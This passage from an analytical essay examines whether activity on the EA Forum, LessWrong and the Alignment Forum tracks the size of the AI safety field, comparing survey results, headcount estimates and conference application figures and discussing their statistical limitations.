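The advisers also chose people they knew of. Someone who writes good posts on LessWrong is easier to notice than someone who does equally good work inside a company, so the selection may exaggerate the forums' importance. The results are also old. Rose thought most of the influences in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so much of what respondents described happened before the Alignment Forum opened.

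### The EA Survey and the Forum's own users

The EA Survey is open to anyone in the effective altruism movement and reaches far more people. More than 3,500 people responded in 2022, and they could select any number of factors from a list of those that had been important for getting them involved. Among highly engaged respondents, 36% selected "the online EA community". Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that this factor had become noticeably more important since 2020.

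That option covers much more than the EA Forum. A respondent might have been thinking of a Facebook group, a Slack workspace or Twitter. In 2024 the survey added the EA Forum as a separate option, and 23% of highly engaged respondents chose it. The figure for the online community fell sharply, to 7% of men and 12% of women, probably because people who had meant the Forum could now choose it directly. A chart of the original option from 2022 to 2024 would therefore make the decline in online discussion look much larger than it was.

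The percentages also depend on where people found the survey. In 2024, about 15% of respondents arrived through Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. When the researchers excluded them, the share of respondents who called that blog important fell from 25% to 17%. Excluding respondents who found the survey through the EA Forum would similarly show how much they affect the survey's estimate of the Forum's influence.

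One reader thought the comparison by engagement was partly circular, because the survey gives attending a major conference as an example of high engagement. This is a smaller problem for the online community, since the scale mentions reading articles and following discussions only as signs of moderate engagement. Attrition is a more serious problem, because people who joined through the Forum and later left the movement are unlikely to answer. The survey therefore can't show how many newcomers the Forum attracted and lost.

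LessWrong's results show why percentages should be reported with counts. In 2014, 44% of respondents said the site was important for getting them involved in effective altruism. Since 2017 the figure has been around 20%, even though activity on LessWrong grew several times over in those later years. Other routes into the movement, especially 80,000 Hours, had also grown, and someone who comes to LessWrong for AI safety may never join effective altruism.

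In the year covered by CEA's 2023 survey of EA Forum users, 13,700 people logged in to the Forum and about 4,400 commented, so roughly two thirds of logged-in users did not comment. Some respondents to CEA's surveys described effects of the Forum that activity counts would not record. One got a job after a reader of their post encouraged them to apply. Another thought they would see at most 10% as much useful discussion of where to give and what to work on if they relied on other platforms such as Twitter.

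People who post are probably more willing to fill in a survey about the site. Answers to the 2023 survey were therefore weighted, partly by whether respondents had posted. If posters made up 40% of respondents but only 10% of users, for example, weighting would reduce their influence on the results to 10%. Weighting can't make the other respondents typical of users who don't post, because a reader who completes a questionnaire about the Forum probably cares more about it than one who ignores the invitation.

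A survey of current users misses people who have moved their conversations elsewhere. In one survey of people in effective altruism, 6.8% said they had stopped engaging with the movement's online spaces. The true share is probably higher, since people who had stopped reading those spaces were less likely to hear about the survey.

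## Forum activity compared with headcounts and conference applications

Surveys can show what influenced people who already work on AI safety, but not how many people do. If forum activity is a good indicator of the field's size, it should rise and fall with headcounts.

### McAleese's two headcounts

Stephen McAleese (2025) estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. Two half-time researchers count as one full-time equivalent.

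For the 2022 estimate, McAleese listed organisations and estimated the number of researchers at each from staff pages, conversations with employees, lists of published authors and LinkedIn. The best guesses added up to 363, with a range of 140 to 761. This range is probably too wide, because McAleese added up all the lowest figures and all the highest, and errors for separate organisations would partly cancel out. An estimate by 80,000 Hours was about 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

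For the 2025 estimate, McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find organisations, then checked their websites. McAleese guessed each organisation's headcount intuitively from its staff page, LinkedIn and recent output. The revised list has 67 active technical organisations with 604 staff and 49 others with 500.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this count covers only people at AI safety organisations, leaving out academics who work on safety in ordinary university departments. The researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, and thought the Center had closer to 18 technical staff than the 10 McAleese had listed. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing. Some entries were too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25 staff, but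 an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Missing organisations make the field look smaller, but they don't necessarily distort its growth rate. If both lists missed half of the field, the rate would still be correct. It would be too low if the missing part grew faster. McAleese suspected that it had, guessing in a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism.

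### How fast the field grew

An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is a factor of 2.75, or about 40% a year (1.40³ ≈ 2.75). Most of the increase was outside technical research.

| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of only 21% a year. This figure is hard to interpret because McAleese had no staff numbers for earlier years and assumed that each organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff in the data for 2010, the year it was founded. The curve therefore leaves out growth within organisations and mostly reflects how often people founded new ones. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this kind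 of research in 2015, compared with about 50 in McAleese's data, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

The data can't support the conclusion that safety research was growing more slowly than research on making AI more capable. At least one reader drew that conclusion by comparing the low rate with a rough estimate of 30 to 40% annual growth in capabilities research.

The 40% figure has the opposite problem. The first version of the 2025 list includes ten non-technical organisations, with 107 staff, that existed by 2021 but weren't on the 2022 list. If McAleese had counted all 107 in 2022, the total would have been about 507 and growth about 30% a year. The true effect is smaller, since some of these organisations must have grown since 2022. But a commenter who went through the 2022 list thought it had too many non-technical researchers and put their number at about 55, which would make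 growth faster.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising because each new search found people who had already been in the field for years. The commenter inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the upward revision came from the new assumption about past staff numbers, so the shortfall may be smaller.

The field almost certainly grew, though its growth rate is uncertain. Even from 761, the top of the 2022 range, growth to 1,100 would be 13% a year. Google Scholar profiles also support this, since McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the rise may come from people renaming work they already did.

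### The EA Forum and EA Global

While the AI safety field was growing, the EA Forum's monthly users fell 35%, from 5,509 in November 2022 to 3,561 in November 2024.

The FTX burst peaked in November 2022. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), Cheng acknowledged that usage was still higher than in early 2022 and that the decline might be a correction after an unusual peak, but she was still concerned about it. Monthly users rose by 82% between October 2021, when CEA's figure was 1,954, and November 2024, or about 21% a year.

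Applications to EA Global, CEA's professional networking conferences, also fell after 2022. CEA's events team published the number of applications and the share it approved. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Year | Conferences | Applications | Approved | Approved applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1,414 | 68% | about 960 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1,768 | 92% | about 1,620 |
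| 2022 | 3 | 5,988 | 76% | about 4,550 |
| 2023 | 3 | 4,036 | 76% | about 3,070 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3,460 | 84% | about 2,920 |

Conference applications fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024. A commenter on Cheng's post compared this with the Forum's 35% decline and concluded that a change in the wider mood had caused both, not the events team or the Forum's team. Another commenter thought the Forum would be especially sensitive to the size of the effective altruism movement because it is aimed at committed members, whereas 80,000 Hours reaches a broader public.

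This explanation is reasonable, but two similar percentages are weak evidence for it. The declines also differed in timing. Applications fell by a third between 2022 and 2023 and by only 14% the year after, while the Forum had about as many monthly users in August 2023 as in August 2022.

Conference applications also depend on money. CEA had cut its support for travel costs, and in 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to go. CEA's events team also blamed limited marketing and a widespread belief that getting in was hard, even though the team approved most applications. Cheng pointed out that funding affects conferences much more than it affects the Forum, which is free to read.

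Cheng once attributed the Forum's decline almost entirely to outside causes, but later came to suspect its atmosphere and the quality of its content. She believed that traffic to 80,000 Hours, which links to the Forum, was still growing, so a shortage of interested people didn't seem to be the whole problem. Growing traffic could also support her earlier view, because people may want career advice from 80,000 Hours without wanting to join a movement whose reputation has suffered.

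### The recovery in 2025

The year 2025 is a partial test of whether the movement's standing drove both declines. If it did, an improvement should have helped both the conferences and the Forum. After two years of moderate decline, engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25% that year and attendance at EA Global by 28%, but the Forum only stopped shrinking.

This result is evidence against a single shared cause, but it isn't decisive, because CEA treated the conferences and the Forum very differently. It moved one of its American conferences to New York and sent more emails to potential applicants, but cut the staff hours it spent on the Forum by more than half.

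The growth in CEA's broadest group, from about 47,000 people to 58,000, is a poor measure of the movement's size. People qualify by taking one of several small steps, such as viewing at least three pages of effectivealtruism.org in a year. The number of visitors who did this rose by about 9,200 in a year when CEA redesigned the website, which could account for most of the group's growth. Logging in to the Forum also qualifies, so CEA's total isn't independent of Forum activity.

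CEA's figures on careers are more useful here. CEA uses public LinkedIn data to count people who took part in its programmes in the previous three years and now have what it considers a high-impact job. The number rose 20%, from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025. About 30% of this growth came from people who already had such jobs and were new to CEA's programmes, but most came from participants who had found new high-impact jobs. CEA's best guess is that the number also grew by about 20% in 2024, when Forum use and conference applications were falling.

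This makes sense if people take a few years to move from reading about a problem to working on it. CEA thinks the figure mainly reflects its programmes from 2023 and 2024. The figure covers every cause that effective altruists work on, so the growth in AI safety jobs alone could be quite different.

### Forum authors in the headcount

McAleese's 2022 headcount isn't a fully independent check on forum activity because part of it came from the Alignment Forum. McAleese downloaded the forum's posts, listed their authors and picked out by hand those who didn't work at any organisation already counted. These 80 people, including independent researchers, students and members of training programmes, made up 29% of the 277 technical researchers in the headcount.

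Suppose 20 independent researchers who had been publishing elsewhere started posting on the Alignment Forum. The headcount would rise by 20 even though nobody had joined the field. An analyst who saw the headcount and the number of forum authors rise together might take this as evidence that forum activity tracks the field's size.

The problem is worse in McAleese's 2022 growth curve, which gave an annual growth rate of 28% for technical researchers. McAleese treated the Alignment Forum as an organisation founded in 2018 that had 50 researchers by 2022, and assumed that every organisation had grown steadily from zero. The forum therefore added 12 or 13 researchers a year to the curve from 2018, regardless of how many people were doing alignment research.

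The 2025 list has no general row for forum authors, though a few independent researchers have their own entries. Dropping that row removes most of the overlap but makes the two years harder to compare. If the 80 forum authors are also excluded from the 2022 count, technical staff grew from 197 to 604, or by about 45% a year. This is much higher than the 26% in the table above and probably an overestimate, because the 2025 list also includes training programmes and research groups that the 2022 list left out.

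McAleese also used Lotka's law, which describes how unevenly researchers publish, to predict that the number of posts would grow in proportion to the number of researchers. On the Alignment Forum, the number of people with *X* posts in six months was roughly 80 ÷ *X*^2.3, which gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. If the number of researchers doubles and the formula otherwise stays the same, each of these groups doubles, and so does the number of posts. But this assumes that newcomers post as often as the people already there, which anyone using posts to measure the field would need to check.

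### Two rising lines

LessWrong seems to fit the headcounts better than the EA Forum does. In his appeal on Manifund, Habryka wrote that LessWrong had grown by a factor of three to nine since 2018 on most measures of activity, including activity on the Alignment Forum. Over about six years, that is 20 to 44% a year, a range that includes the headcount growth of both technical staff (26%) and the whole field (40%).

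But a range this wide would fit many things that grew quickly in those years. Any two series that rise steadily will be strongly correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other. The table gives invented figures for a field and a forum that both grow every year.

| Year | Researchers | Change | Posts a month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 200 | |
| 2 | 120 | +20 | 260 | +60 |
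| 3 | 150 | +30 | 280 | +20 |
| 4 | 165 | +15 | 340 | +60 |
| 5 | 200 | +35 | 360 | +20 |
| 6 | 220 | +20 | 420 | +60 |

The numbers of researchers and posts have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, but their yearly changes have a correlation of −0.94. The forum grew least in the years when the field grew most, so a jump in posts would usually be a misleading sign of faster hiring. Comparing yearly changes is therefore a better test of whether posts track the field's growth than comparing totals.

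McAleese's two headcount estimates give only one change over time, which isn't enough to correlate with forum activity. The charts in the 2025 analysis have a point for every year, but McAleese derived those points from founding dates and current staff numbers, so correlating them with forum activity would mostly test McAleese's assumptions. Yearly counts of safety papers at conferences are better suited to this comparison.

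### After 2022

| Measure | Period | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff | 2022 to 2025 | +175% | +40% |
| EA Forum monthly users | November 2022 to November 2024 | −35% | −20% |
| EA Global applications | 2022 to 2024 | −42% | −24% |

Staff numbers rose after 2022 while EA Forum activity fell, and errors in the headcounts can't explain a difference that large. A 35% decline from 400 people would have left about 260. None of McAleese's critics suggested a number close to that, and most thought the estimate of 1,100 was too low.

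The periods don't match exactly because there is no headcount for 2024, so the headcounts alone can't rule out that the field shrank along with the Forum and then grew very quickly in 2025. Founding dates, which don't depend on forum activity, are evidence against this. The first version of the 2025 list has 25 technical organisations founded in 2023 or 2024, the two years when the EA Forum was losing users. They have 219 staff between them and include METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

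The new organisations may also explain why the two measures diverged. The UK institute has 75 staff across the technical and non-technical lists, and the EU's AI Office has 50. Many of these people probably came from government or the AI industry and had no particular reason to join the EA Forum. This would also fit the claim in Habryka's appeal that the vast majority of public thinking about the risk of an AI catastrophe had taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, "especially before 2022".

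The EA Forum's total number of users is a poor guide to the size of AI safety after 2022. The number of users interested in AI safety might be a better guide, but the published figures don't separate them from people who came for global health or animal welfare. If many of the global health and animal welfare users left, the Forum's AI safety readership could have held steady or grown while the total fell.

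The comparison is less informative for LessWrong. Its activity peaked in 2023, dipped in 2024 and rose again in 2025, and without a headcount for each year, nobody can tell whether staff numbers changed in the same way.

Forum activity and staff numbers could also diverge because forum activity reflects interest in the field, while the number of jobs depends on how much money funders, companies and governments provide. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the field's 2025 headcount, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A headcount therefore leaves out most people who want to enter the field, though some of them may well be posting on LessWrong.

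Forum activity may also predict staff numbers a few years ahead. The EA Forum grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and the new organisations of 2023 and 2024 may have hired some of the people who discovered AI safety there. If so, hiring from the movement should slow around 2026 or 2027, after the Forum's decline. A new headcount that recorded how each person entered the field could test this.
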